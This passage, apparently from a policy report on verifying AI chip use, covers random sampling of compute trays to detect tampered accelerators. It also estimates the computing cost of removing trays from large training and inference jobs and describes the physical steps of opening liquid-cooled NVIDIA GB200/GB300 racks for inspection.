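Opening every tray in a few racks would be quicker, but it would make the sample much weaker. Thirteen racks contain 234 trays, slightly more than the 230 required. But if the tampered chips fill 14 of the site's roughly 1,400 racks, 13 racks chosen at random have only about a 12% chance of including any of them. The International Plant Protection Convention calls this cluster sampling and says it works well when pests are likely to be scattered at random, which tampered chips probably won't be.

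### Small sites and small violations

The total number of chips at a site barely affects the formula. If 1% are altered, each draw has a 1% chance of selecting an altered one, whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million. But if inspectors are looking for a fixed number of altered chips, those chips make up a smaller share of a larger site, and the sample has to grow. For a 90% chance of detection with d = 1:

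| Chips in the pool | Sample if 1% are tampered | Sample if 1,000 are tampered |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 230 | 22 |
| 100,000 | 230 | 230 |
| 440,000 | 230 | 1,012 |
| 1,000,000 | 230 | 2,302 |

A rule that inspectors must examine a fixed percentage of chips everywhere would be much more likely to catch tampering at large sites than at small ones. If 1% of a site's chips had been tampered with, examining 1% of them would almost certainly expose the tampering at a site with 100,000 chips, but would have only about a 10% chance of doing so at a site with 1,000.

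At small sites the formula slightly overstates the sample size needed, because inspectors do not examine the same chip twice and each clean chip makes the remaining ones more likely to be altered. A site with 1,000 chips, ten of them altered, needs 205 examinations. One with 300 chips, three of them altered, needs 161, more than half the site. With d = 0.5, even examining all 300 would give only an 87.5% chance of detection, so inspectors would have to examine some of them again. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) shows a similar effect in the search for hidden groups of chips. In one scenario with groups of 2,048 chips, halving the chance that a visit to the right building succeeds raises the number of visits required each year from 329 to 1,525.

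Three altered chips are unlikely to be worth that effort. The IAEA avoids such cases by starting from the amount of material that could do harm. In Geist's example, a power plant has 100 fuel assemblies, each with 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA's threshold for this material is 75 kilograms, so someone would have to divert at least 15 assemblies to reach it. Checking five assemblies gives a 50% chance of detecting a diversion of that size.

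There is no agreed threshold for AI chips. Baker and colleagues focus on the use of thousands of chips for several months, which would be a few percent of a site with 100,000. Shavit's calculations include a smaller case, a training run of about 10²⁵ operations that 314 Nvidia H100 chips could finish in a year. Catching it would take 771 samples a year from a pool of 100,000 chips and about 77,000 from a pool of 10 million. Shavit notes that faster chips make detection harder because the same run needs fewer of them.

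Thresholds can also be too high for the purpose. CNAS would ideally keep smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, but its proposed sampling program is designed to detect the loss of 10,000 chips out of a million, which takes 229 inspections. Detecting a loss of 100 with the same confidence would take about 23,000. Because random sampling is a poor way to find small violations, inspectors would also need leads on particular chips. They should add suspicious chips to the random sample rather than replace it with them, since an operator may learn what arouses suspicion. Inspecting chips removed for repair can't replace the random sample either, because the operator helps decide which chips are removed.

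The other difficulty is that an operator, or a government directing several operators, can divide a large violation among many sites. Shavit proposes treating all the owners as one and sampling from their combined stock. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Detecting tampering with 10,000 of them would take about 4,650 examinations, or about 23 for every 100,000 chips. Detecting tampering with 1,000 would take about 46,500.

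In a pooled program, each chip should have the same chance of selection wherever it is, so larger sites need more visits or larger samples. Export audits could follow the same principle. Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, estimates that if auditors visit larger sites more often, about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. Pooling makes small sites manageable because inspectors can skip most of them in any given year, as long as no site can be sure of being skipped. But 23 clean chips from a site of 100,000 reveal little about that site, so a government that distrusts a particular operator would still want the full sample of 230 trays there.

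## What it costs to take chips out of a running training job

In synchronous training, removing a single tray can halt every other chip in the job. The amount of computing lost therefore depends mainly on how the job stops and restarts, and on whether the operator knew the stop was coming. If each chip worked alone, the loss would be small. A sample of 230 trays from a site with 100,000 chips contains 920 chips, and taking them all out of service for a day would remove less than 1% of that day's computing.

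### How a run stops and restarts

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, every chip processes its share of the data and computes how the model's parameters should change. The chips then combine their results so they all begin the next step with the same model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Meta on about 98,000 GPUs, where a step takes around 20 seconds.

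If one chip disappears, the others finish their own calculations and wait for the missing result. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), PyTorch, a widely used training library, waits about ten minutes by default before reporting an error. ByteDance's own monitoring system, ByteRobust, detects a lost GPU in about ten seconds. A person or a program then has to find the faulty machine. For failures with a clear error message this takes ByteDance 2 to 15 minutes, but one obscure fault took more than an hour and a half.

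After that the job can restart. Salpekar and colleagues timed each stage of a restart at Meta. Finding replacement chips takes up to five minutes if the job releases all its machines and requests a new set, and much less if the operator keeps a few spares ready. Reconnecting the chips to each other takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. Every chip also has to load its software and its part of the latest checkpoint, which takes roughly the same time at any scale. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes instead of 20 seconds, because the software has to prepare its calculations and fetch new data.

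A restart at 100,000 GPUs takes up to ten minutes in total, even after much engineering work to shorten it. Meta could not repeat its tests at this size to average out the noise because they are so expensive. Wan and colleagues found that restarts with only about 10,000 GPUs often took more than ten minutes before ByteDance improved its system. Fifteen minutes therefore seems a reasonable planning figure for a very large job whose operator is competent but not exceptional.

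### Checkpoints and planned stops

A restarted job resumes from its last checkpoint and has to repeat whatever it did after that. Frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work, but writing each one takes time. Suppose that a write halts training for a time W, that failures come every M on average, and that the operator saves a checkpoint every T. The job spends about W/T of its time writing. A failure strikes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints and destroys T/2 of work, so the job loses another T/(2M) of its time to repetition. The sum of the two losses is smallest when they are equal, which gives

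T = √(2WM).

The Young-Daly rule gives the checkpoint interval that minimizes the total time a job loses to writing checkpoints and redoing work after failures. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) applies it to jobs at Meta. If writing a checkpoint takes one minute and failures come every three hours, the best interval is about 19 minutes, and the two losses together take up about 11% of the time. If failures come every 18 minutes, the best interval is six minutes and the losses rise to about a third, not counting restart time.

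Operators of large clusters therefore try to save checkpoints with almost no delay to training. ByteRobust copies the model's state into ordinary memory and onto neighbouring machines while the GPUs keep computing. In tests on 16,384 GPUs, Wan and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every step and slowed training by less than 0.9%. For a 20-second step, each checkpoint adds about 0.18 seconds. With a failure every 18 minutes, the Young-Daly rule gives an interval of about 20 seconds, so saving at every step is roughly the right choice.

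Meta's system normally writes checkpoints to permanent storage less often, every 100 steps or about every 33 minutes. If a job had only those checkpoints to go back to, a sudden failure would destroy about 17 minutes of work on average. Detecting the failure takes another minute, locating it takes 2 to 15 minutes, and restarting takes 10, so the whole job loses 30 to 43 minutes. If the operator instead stops the job just after a checkpoint to remove a tray it has already identified, the job loses only the 10 minutes needed to restart.

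*TrainMover* (2024), a paper on software that keeps training running through interruptions, also distinguishes planned interruptions, such as scheduled maintenance, from sudden failures. Wan and colleagues likewise count only restart time as lost when engineers stop a job themselves. Such stops are common. Changes to code or data accounted for 17.3% of the training incidents that ByteDance recorded over three months.

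Inspectors may not need to stop the job just for an inspection. ByteDance holds non-urgent software changes until the next failure interrupts the job, or for 24 hours at most. Meta's research clusters can leave a machine with a minor fault in place until its current job finishes. Inspectors could similarly list the trays they want and have the operator leave them out at the next restart, which would add almost no downtime. With 100,000 chips, the wait for a restart would probably be less than an hour. But the operator would know during that wait which trays the inspectors had picked, so the freeze on hardware and firmware changes would already have to be in force.

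Small jobs fail less often, so the wait for a failure is longer, but deliberately stopping a small job wastes little computing time. A 15-minute restart of a job on 1,024 chips loses 256 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour.

### How often large runs stop anyway

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is one of the most detailed public records of a single large training run. It covers 54 days in which Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs and the job stopped 466 times. Meta planned 47 of the stops, mostly for firmware upgrades and changes to settings or data. The other 419 were unexpected. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of these, and GPU problems alone caused 58.7%. Automated systems handled all but three of the interruptions without significant manual work, and the job spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

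The job stopped once every 2.8 hours on average. Wan and colleagues give this figure as the time between hardware failures, but it also includes planned stops and software faults. The job lost less than 10% of its 1,296 hours, so it lost less than 17 minutes per stop on average.

Stopping a large job also disturbs the power supply. During the Llama 3 run, the data center's demand could change by tens of megawatts in an instant when thousands of GPUs paused or resumed together. Meta's newer system smooths such changes, but in one test the smoothing added 45 seconds to a stall. A planned stop at least gives the operator time to reduce power gradually.

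Later runs spent a larger share of their time training. ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues report that a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs reached 95–97%, and that faulty GPU memory was the most common cause of interruptions. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives 93% for Gemini 2.5, which trained on several groups of 8,960 TPUs in more than one data center, and 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run.

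The effect of removing chips is less clear for a job with 100,000 of them. Kokolis and colleagues project a failure every 1.8 hours for a job with 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes for one with 131,072. Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, which fits that projection. If each failure halts the whole job for ten of those 18 minutes, the job can train only 44% of the time, and some of that time may go to repeating lost work.

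This may be too pessimistic. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs, with the usual eight per server, would stop about every 50 minutes, and a ten-minute restart would leave 80% of the time for training. A bigger network may add failures, which could explain part of the gap. Even at the lower rate, the job would stop about 29 times a day, so one more stop for an inspection, planned in advance, would add little.

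New hardware tends to be less reliable. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 recently introduced accelerators where availability rose from 86.3% in March 2025 to 98.3% in August. Patel and Nishball wrote in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (August 2025) that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the GB200 rack, and that the copper connections between its trays were still unreliable even after long testing. That was early in the product's life, and operators have since installed hundreds of thousands of GB200 and GB300 chips. But the long runs at ByteDance and Meta used older servers with eight GPUs each, so they provide little evidence of how well a job would keep running after losing part of a 72-chip rack.

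In a rack, one missing chip can make many healthy ones unusable. Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, simulated a 32,000-GPU cluster whose jobs divide each layer of a model among 64 closely linked GPUs. When 0.1% of the GPUs (about 30) failed at random locations, only 94% of the cluster remained usable, which left nearly 2,000 GPUs out of use.

A random sample of trays would have a similar effect. The 230 trays would come from about 210 of the site's roughly 1,400 racks. If a job could use only complete racks, removing all the trays at once would reduce its capacity by about 15%, even though the inspectors had taken less than 1% of the chips. Random sampling gives inspectors the best evidence, but it is also the most disruptive way to choose trays because it spreads them across so many racks.

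### Keeping a run going without some chips

The simplest remedy is to keep spares. ByteDance estimates how many machines are likely to fail at the same time and keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases. For a job on 1,024 machines with 16 GPUs each, that means four spare machines, or 0.4% of the total. The spares have already passed their tests and loaded their software, so they can join the job soon after being woken. Wan and colleagues found that restarting with spares after a machine failure was up to about 11 times as fast as resubmitting the whole job.

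ByteDance also removes healthy machines from a job to save time. When ByteRobust can't quickly identify the faulty machine, it removes a whole group, typically eight, even though usually only one or two are faulty. If losing six or seven good machines is acceptable for the sake of restarting sooner, losing a few good trays to an inspection should be acceptable too, as long as spares are available. A pool of spares sized for failures would not cover 230 trays, so the operator would need extra spares or the inspectors would have to take the trays in batches.

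Google designs its TPU clusters with spare capacity. A full cluster of its Ironwood chips has 9,216 TPUs in 144 racks of 64. Optical switches with tiny moving mirrors connect the racks and can change the connections in milliseconds. Jouppi and colleagues describe the cluster running four popular jobs of about 2,000 chips each, with 16 racks left over as substitutes. If a tray is lost, operators can replace its rack with a spare without moving any hardware. The job still has to recover its state, but it can continue on the same number of chips.

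Another approach, elastic data parallelism, lets the job shrink temporarily. The operator divides the chips into replicas, each of which holds a complete copy of the model and trains on different data. If a chip fails, its replica drops out and the others continue. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 98,304 GPUs in 12 replicas. When they killed one replica, the other 11 paused for about three minutes, then continued at full speed. When the missing replica rejoined, everything paused again for about 100 seconds.

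Two fixes made after the test should cut the total pause from nearly five minutes to about three. Meta calculates that, with a failure every 18 minutes, the job would then train effectively 80% of the time, compared with 44% if every failure stopped the whole job. With the pauses measured in the test, the figure would be about 72%. In smaller experiments with 256 GPUs, removing and restoring replicas had no lasting effect on the model's quality.

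*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, describes a way to make chips depend on each other even less. Groups of chips, called learners, train separately and exchange parts of the model in the background, so no group has to wait for a missing one. The team simulated 150,000 chips that each failed about once a year. A conventional job did useful work 72% of the time, and a job that could shrink after failures did so 88% of the time. This rose to 98% with eight learners and 99% with 16. Real training runs on thousands of chips produced models about as good as those from conventional training. If labs widely adopt such methods, removing a tray will disturb only the learner it belongs to.

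Arfeen and colleagues handle lost chips within the rack. A group of 64 GPUs that loses two continues with 62 and takes on slightly less work. In simulation, the whole job loses at most about 3% of its speed even with many failures, or less than 1% if the rack can supply extra power to the remaining chips. Without this method, the job would need spares equal to 7.6% of its GPUs to stay at full size. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chameleon*, tested software that chooses among several ways of continuing after a failure. Training stayed within 11% of normal speed, but the test used only 32 chips.

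These methods let the calculation continue without a missing chip. Removing the chip's tray may still force the operator to shut down the rest of the rack, depending on the cooling and electrical connections.

An operator could also reserve spare trays in every rack. A job that uses groups of 64 GPUs needs only 16 of a rack's 18 trays, so if inspectors select a working tray, one of the two free trays can take its place. But keeping two trays idle loses 192 GPU-hours per rack every day, even without an inspection, while removing one tray loses 96 GPU-hours on the day of the inspection. Reserving trays makes sense only if the operator already wants them to cover failures.

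Duplicating the calculations adds even more overhead. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads copies of the work among groups of chips so that if one chip is missing, others can supply its results. This takes two to three times as much computation, which might be worthwhile with hundreds of thousands of chips and constant failures, but never for inspections alone.

### The price in GPU-hours and dollars

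The basic calculation multiplies the number of idle chips by the hours they are idle. A 15-minute restart of 100,000 chips loses 25,000 GPU-hours, which can be converted into money using rental prices. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median on-demand price of $5.45 per GPU-hour in November 2026 for the newest chips, including NVIDIA's B200 and B300.

| Event | GPU-hours | Cost at $5.45 |
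|---|---|---|
| One four-chip tray out for a day | 96 | $520 |
| One 72-chip rack out for a day | 1,728 | $9,400 |
| One of 12 replicas dropped and restored (98,304 chips, three-minute pause) | 5,900 | $32,000 |
| Planned ten-minute restart of 100,000 chips | 16,700 | $91,000 |
| Planned 15-minute restart of 100,000 chips | 25,000 | $136,000 |
| Sudden failure: the same restart plus 17 minutes of repeated work | 53,000 | $288,000 |

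One 15-minute restart costs as much as keeping 260 trays out for a day. The way inspectors organise their visit therefore matters more than how many trays they take. Suppose they want all 230 trays at a site where one job uses all 100,000 chips:

- If the operator stops the job once, removes every tray and continues without them for a day, the total is about 47,000 GPU-hours, or $257,000. That is 2% of the site's output for the day.
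- If each tray also keeps the rest of its rack idle for the day, the total rises to about 390,000 GPU-hours, or $2.1 million.
- If the operator restarts the job separately for every tray, the restarts alone cost 5.75 million GPU-hours, or $31 million, which is more than two full days of the site's output.

The last arrangement would be absurd, but an operator could cite its cost to discourage inspections. Inspectors could check such estimates against the operator's records of how long the job takes to recover from ordinary failures.

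Elastic training saves GPU-hours when inspectors want trays from only one or two replicas, but for a large sample, stopping the whole job once loses fewer. A random sample of 230 trays would include about 19 from each of Meta's 12 replicas. Dropping and restoring the replicas one at a time would lose about 70,000 GPU-hours, while a single planned ten-minute restart would lose about 16,000.

Returning the trays need not cause another restart. The operator can test them, add them to the pool of spares, and use them to replace trays that fail later. The testing must be good, because a tray that comes back slightly damaged can set the job back far more than its absence did. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, seven faulty machines caused 37 interruptions by corrupting calculations, and finding each cause took several hours to several days. Wan and colleagues found that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only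 about 70% of such faults.

The dollar figures are less certain than the GPU-hours because rental prices can change quickly. Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about AI markets, cites an index on which the B200's price rose from $2.31 per hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, lists $10.50 to $27 per GPU-hour for a complete GB200 rack. At those rates, taking a rack out for a day would cost $18,000 to $47,000.

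These are prices that customers pay, and an operator's own costs are lower. Patel and Nishball estimated in 2025 that a GB200 rack cost about $3.9 million, including its share of networking and storage. Spread over five years, that comes to about $1.24 per GPU-hour, or $2,100 per rack per day, before electricity and staff. Rental prices are the better measure of what an inspection costs if the operator has customers waiting for every chip. If some chips would have been idle anyway, the inspection may cost almost nothing.

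### Chips that serve users

An inference fleet, which answers users' requests, normally runs many separate copies of a model. The operator can "drain" one copy by sending it no new requests, letting it finish the ones it has, and then switching it off while the others keep working. The operator doesn't have to reload a checkpoint or restart a large job, and loses only the time that copy's chips sit idle.

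A copy can still be large. Many leading models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the model into specialised parts that may sit on different chips. *ReviveMoE* (2026) covers how to restore such a service quickly after a hardware failure, when the remaining chips have to take over or reload the missing parts. If one copy fills a whole rack, draining it for a day loses 1,728 GPU-hours even if inspectors want only one tray, though this is far less than the loss from restarting a job on 100,000 chips. The operator can also drain the copy at a quiet time of day, when it has more copies running than its users need.

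Reinforcement learning falls between inference and ordinary training. Some chips generate attempts at a task, and others use the results to update the model. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a system that limits a failure to the group where it occurred and keeps the attempts already generated. Removing a chip that generates attempts should therefore be about as disruptive as removing one from an inference fleet, while removing a chip that updates the model is closer to interrupting ordinary training.

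Inspectors still have to take the trays selected by the random draw, but they can let the operator decide the order. Trays that serve users can come out as soon as their copy of the model has finished its current requests, and trays in a training job can wait for the job's next checkpoint. This works only if the freeze covers every selected tray until inspectors have it in front of them.

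## Getting to a chip inside a liquid-cooled rack

Technicians can slide a compute tray out of an NVIDIA rack in a few movements, and vendors publish instructions for doing it. The accelerators are still hidden under metal cold plates. Lifting a cold plate is slower and riskier, and vendors publish much less about it. Inspectors should therefore decide in advance whether they need to see the chips themselves or only the boards around them.

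### The front and back of the rack

NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 racks are among the most widely deployed, and several manufacturers sell versions of them. Lenovo's GB300 version is 2.3 metres tall and 60 centimetres wide, according to its product guide. The frame weighs 185 kilograms. The 18 compute trays weigh 29 kilograms each and the nine switch trays 17 kilograms each, adding 675 kilograms, not counting the power equipment, pipes and coolant. A diagram presented at Hot Chips (2025), a chip industry conference, shows the switch trays in the middle, with ten compute trays on one side and eight on the other.

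Network cables plug into the front of each compute tray. Everything else connects at the back, according to NVIDIA's (2025) user guide for the GB200 rack. Pipes called manifolds carry coolant up and down the rack. A metal busbar supplies direct current at about 50 volts, which power shelves produce from the building's alternating current. Four cable cartridges, which NVIDIA says contain more than 5,000 copper cables in total, connect the compute trays to the switch trays.

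The coolant and copper connectors are "blind-mate", meaning they connect when someone pushes the tray in and disconnect when someone pulls it out, so nobody has to reach behind the rack to unplug a hose.

The rack needs this much plumbing because it draws so much power, up to 155 kilowatts at peak in Lenovo's GB300 version. Liquid removes about 90% of the heat and fans remove the rest. A GB300 rack needs 59 litres of coolant a minute if the coolant arrives at 25°C, and 177 if it arrives at 45°C.

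### Taking out a tray

The operator first drains the tray, so that the scheduling software stops sending it new work. At sites that use NVIDIA's Mission Control software, the operator should also mark the tray as under maintenance. Otherwise, NVIDIA's automatic repair program, which checks every five minutes for drained trays with certain fault labels, such as "Not responding", may restart it. A restart would interrupt the inspection and could erase whatever was in the tray's memory.

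Inspectors should authenticate the four accelerators before the power goes off, because a chip without power cannot answer a cryptographic query. They can then watch whether those four serial numbers disappear from the network when technicians shut the tray down. This is some evidence that they have the right tray, although an operator that controls the network could fake the disappearance.

Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* covers the physical work on a GB300 rack:

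1. The technician powers off the tray and unplugs its external cables.
2. The technician opens the handles on both sides, slides the tray out until it stops, presses two latches and moves the tray onto a lift.
3. The technician puts covers on the four copper-link connectors and caps on the two coolant connectors.
4. After removing the rails from the tray's sides, the technician attaches hoses and blows the coolant out with compressed air, which takes about five minutes.
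5. The technician fills the empty coolant channels with nitrogen at 25 psi (about 1.7 bar) and attaches a tag with the date, the pressure, the type of coolant and the technician's name.

The nitrogen is probably meant to protect a tray in storage or transit, since Lenovo's packing instructions come next. A same-day inspection might not need it.

Lenovo warns against leaving several trays open at once, because the rack could tip over. This restriction will rarely slow down a random-sample inspection, since nearly every tray would come from a different rack.

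### What the inspector can see

Each step reveals a little more, and few of the steps have a published duration:

| Stage | What comes into view | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| Tray in the rack | Network ports, drives and indicator lights on the front panel | None needed |
| Tray on the lift | Coolant, power and copper-link connectors at the back | None |
| Coolant drained | Nothing new | About 5 minutes |
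| Cover off | Boards, management controllers, cables and the tops of the cold plates | None |
| Cold plate off | Tops of the chip packages and the power circuits next to them | None |

The cover of Lenovo's tray comes off without tools. Removing it may be enough if the safeguard is in the management module, one of the locations Petrie and Aarne considered. They also considered the network adapters. Fans cool the adapters in NVIDIA's GB200 tray, but Lenovo's tray for the newer GB300 has cold plates on the adapters too, so an inspector sees less of them.

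The cold plate has to press against the accelerator because a GB300 GPU can draw 1,400 watts. A thin layer of heat-conducting material fills the tiny gaps between the plate and the package. Soft putty pads carry heat to the plate from nearby parts, such as the GPU's voltage regulators. The plate therefore hides the package and some of the circuits around it, which are among the places an inspector would most like to look.

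Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* for the GB300 rack cover replacing trays, drives, manifolds, cable cartridges and the busbar, but not removing a cold plate. Presumably Lenovo expects customers to swap the whole tray and leave the rest to a repair center.

The closest public guide is Lenovo's *Remove the GB200-NVL4 board*, which covers a different machine built around GB200 chips. Before reaching the cold plate, the technician removes the tray's cover, a cross bar, the rear wall, a board that links the GPUs, several smaller modules, internal power bars and all the cables attached to the board. The technician then attaches a special handle to the plate with eight screws, loosens another 15 or 21 screws (the number depends on the configuration) in a set order, and turns the plate over onto a support. The job also requires jigs made for this model. Lenovo doesn't say how long it takes,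 but it seems likely to take hours rather than minutes, and the tray has a second board that requires the same procedure.

The order in which technicians loosen the screws matters. For another liquid-cooled server, Lenovo's *Remove rear B200 GPU cold plate module* tells them to loosen each screw by one full turn, in the order on the plate's label, before undoing the screws completely. This probably keeps the pressure on the chips even.

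Once the plate is off, inspectors should photograph the old heat-conducting material before the technician wipes it away with alcohol pads. An unusual or disturbed layer may mean that someone has lifted the plate before, though possibly for an ordinary repair. After cleaning, the inspector can see the top of each package but needs other instruments to examine the underside and the circuits inside.

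Inspectors could open every sampled tray but lift the cold plates on only some of them. This saves work if most plausible alterations are visible on the boards, but it doesn't help against an alteration that shows only under a plate. If inspectors lifted the plates on a randomly chosen quarter of the trays, they would need to pull 920 trays instead of 230 for the same chance of finding such an alteration, and they would still lift the plates on about 230.

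### Putting the tray back

After lifting a cold plate, technicians need to replace the material underneath before reinstalling it. Lenovo's guide for its B200 server, *Install the front B200 GPU cold plate module*, says that they must use new putty pads every time they remove the coolant loop. An inspection team would need the right pads for each model on its list.

After work on the cold plates, the tray also needs a leak test. Lenovo's *Install a compute tray to the rack* describes a pressure check that is optional for newly delivered trays, which arrive filled with nitrogen. The technician then pumps in fresh coolant until no more bubbles appear, and opens and closes a valve several times to release trapped air. Before sliding the tray in, the technician inspects the connectors. Lenovo says not to use the tray if any are damaged, missing or dirty.

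After servicing, the tray has to be tested. NVIDIA (2025) recommends a stress test in its service manual for the GB200 rack. The test takes about 20 minutes and covers the processors, memory and storage. Mission Control has its own validation for repaired trays, which includes a demanding calculation, and returns a tray to service only if it passes.

When a tray is replaced, NVIDIA's process also updates the firmware to the versions the site requires. The update may overwrite firmware that inspectors have just checked, so they would want to check it again afterwards.

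The draining and the stress test together take about 25 minutes, but the time for the other steps is a guess until someone measures it. One to two hours per tray seems plausible if the cold plates stay on, and perhaps half a day if they come off. At two hours each, 230 trays would take 460 crew-hours, so ten crews working around the clock would need nearly two days. The freeze on moving hardware would have to last that long unless inspectors could seal the trays they had not yet inspected.

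Spare trays could shorten the time each rack is missing a tray. Lenovo recommends keeping spares equal to at least 2% of the trays in use. A site with 100,000 accelerators and 25,000 trays would then have at least 500 spares, more than twice the number inspectors would take. These spares sit on a shelf, so they take longer to bring into service than the loaded and tested machines that ByteDance keeps ready for its training jobs.

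When technicians replace a tray, however, NVIDIA has them move several parts from the old one to the new one: the boot drive, the cache drives, both management controllers and the TPM, a security chip that stores cryptographic keys. If a safeguard depends on any of these, the part that inspectors want to see may already be in use in another tray. Inspectors should examine these parts before anyone moves them, or require the operator to fit new ones. The operator will probably want to keep the drives anyway, because they may hold a tenant's data.

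### The other 68 accelerators

The rest of the rack can probably keep running while one tray is out. The GPUs communicate through the switch trays, so removing a compute tray doesn't cut the links between the remaining GPUs. The coolant connectors have valves that close when they separate, so coolant can keep flowing to the other trays. A blank panel can cover the empty slot.

NVIDIA's repair instructions also suggest that a compute tray can be removed while the rest of the rack runs. To replace a switch tray, technicians power down the whole rack and later restart every compute tray in it. For a compute tray, NVIDIA describes powering down and unplugging the tray but doesn't call for shutting down the rack. Lenovo's *Installation Guidelines* likewise refer to turning off "the corresponding compute tray". None of this explicitly guarantees that the other 68 accelerators will run undisturbed,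 and operators may prefer to stop the whole rack as a precaution. Inspectors could ask operators how they handle ordinary repairs.

Even if the rest of the rack stays on, a job that needs complete racks will leave it idle. Testing could also affect the other trays. NVIDIA's validation for a repaired tray runs its main calculation on that tray alone, but its more thorough single-rack test also uses the other trays and has a default time limit of four hours. A four-hour run would take up 288 GPU-hours, three times as many as are lost when one tray is out for a day. Inspectors have no obvious need for the longer test, but a cautious operator might insist on it.

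Examining a switch tray takes all 72 accelerators out of service while technicians work on it. Inspectors might have reason to examine one if a bandwidth limit depended on the switches.

### What can go wrong

The most obvious danger is electric shock from spilled coolant, which Lenovo warns about. It requires a spill kit, eye protection and gloves. The 50-volt busbar stays live while the rest of the rack is running, and the power shelves take in 200 to 277 volts. Recently used parts may be hot. Lenovo estimates the noise at the back of a working rack at around 92 decibels, so inspectors will need hearing protection and a way to communicate without shouting.

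A leak can damage the tray and the equipment below it. NVIDIA's repair software treats a reported leak as a reason to open a support case at once, without trying to restart the tray.

Contaminated coolant may not cause trouble right away, but the contamination can spread to many trays because they share a loop. Lenovo approves only certain coolants, some based on glycol and some on treated water, and has technicians keep fresh and used liquid in separate labelled containers. Inspectors should use the site's coolant and let the operator's staff handle it.

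The copper-link connectors wear and collect dirt. A damaged connector on a tray may put only four accelerators out of service, but damage to the matching connector in the rack could require replacing a cable cartridge that many trays share. Patel and Nishball found in 2025 that the copper links were a weak point of the GB200 rack even without inspectors pulling trays.

Poor contact under a cold plate is harder to spot. The accelerator may run hot and slow down, or fail weeks later under a heavier load. A 20-minute stress test will catch the worst cases and probably miss some marginal ones. Static electricity can also cause damage that does not show up at first. Hidden faults like these can interrupt a large job many times, so operators will worry about anyone touching working equipment.

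Nobody has published a rate of damage from opening trays. As an illustration, if one in a hundred became unusable, the operator would lose two or three trays in a sample of 230. At Patel and Nishball's estimate of $3.9 million per rack, that would be roughly half a million dollars, about twice the cost of the computing lost when one planned stop covers the whole sample. Careful handling could therefore matter as much to an operator as a short interruption.

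Opening a tray could also affect the warranty. Lenovo sells the GB300 rack with a three-year warranty and handles support for the rack as a whole, under the rack's serial number. NVIDIA tells GB200 customers to read its terms before any modification or repair, and warns that using parts other than the specified ones will void the product's safety certification. Because a regulator's inspection is an unusual reason to open a tray, the operator would want the vendor's written agreement that it does not affect coverage, and someone would have to pay for faults that appear later.

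### How other designs change the work

Two racks with the same chips can have different trays. Slides on Meta's Catalina system at Hot Chips (2025) include a version of the GB200 tray with two GPUs instead of four. At a site that used only these trays, inspectors would still need to inspect about 230 trays to detect tampering in 1% of them, but they would take half as many GPUs out of service. Catalina also has separate units that transfer heat from the coolant to the air, so its plumbing differs from that of a site with its own water supply.

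Trays in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation should be easier to service. NVIDIA says they are modular, have no internal cables, and can be assembled and serviced up to 18 times as fast as Blackwell's. Having no cables would remove one of the slowest steps in reaching a board and the risk of reconnecting a cable wrongly. But the figure is the seller's best case, and it does not show how long it takes to lift a cold plate. The trays are also fully liquid-cooled, so opening the cover may reveal less of the board than in a GB200. NVIDIA has added liquid cooling to the busbar too.

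Denser racks will probably be harder to work on. In 2025, NVIDIA presented Kyber, a rack for its Rubin Ultra chips. The design has 144 GPU packages, draws about 600 kilowatts, and uses vertical blades that stand side by side like books. NVIDIA planned to supply such racks with direct current at 800 volts, which is far more dangerous than 50 volts. A technician's mistake could also affect more accelerators in a denser rack.

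In Google's TPU clusters, each tray holds four chips. The chips in a rack pass data directly to their neighbours, without a central switch, so removing a tray leaves a gap in the network. Google would therefore switch in a spare rack, as it does after a failure. Inspecting one tray would take all 64 of the rack's chips out of a large job, but the job could restart with the spare rack while technicians work. Google designs these machines mainly for its own use, so inspectors would depend on it for instructions.

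Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 spreads 384 accelerators over 12 racks, with four more racks for switches, and connects them with optical fibre. Each server holds eight accelerators, so an inspector who wants one has to take out all eight, twice as many as in an NVIDIA rack. Technicians also have to unplug fibres and keep their ends clean, since a speck of dust can weaken a link. Huawei has announced a much larger system, the Atlas 950, with 8,192 accelerators in 160 cabinets. A chip in that system could be part of a much larger job, although each server would be a smaller share of the system.

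With immersion cooling, servers sit in a tank of liquid that does not conduct electricity. Before anyone can examine a server, technicians lift it straight up with a hoist and let it drip. Inspectors often get a clearer view because there are no cold plates to remove, but metal heat spreaders cover some chips. The liquid leaves a film that may interfere with photography, labels and seals. The largest AI sites mostly use cold plates, so few inspectors are likely to encounter immersion tanks soon.

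### Who should do the work

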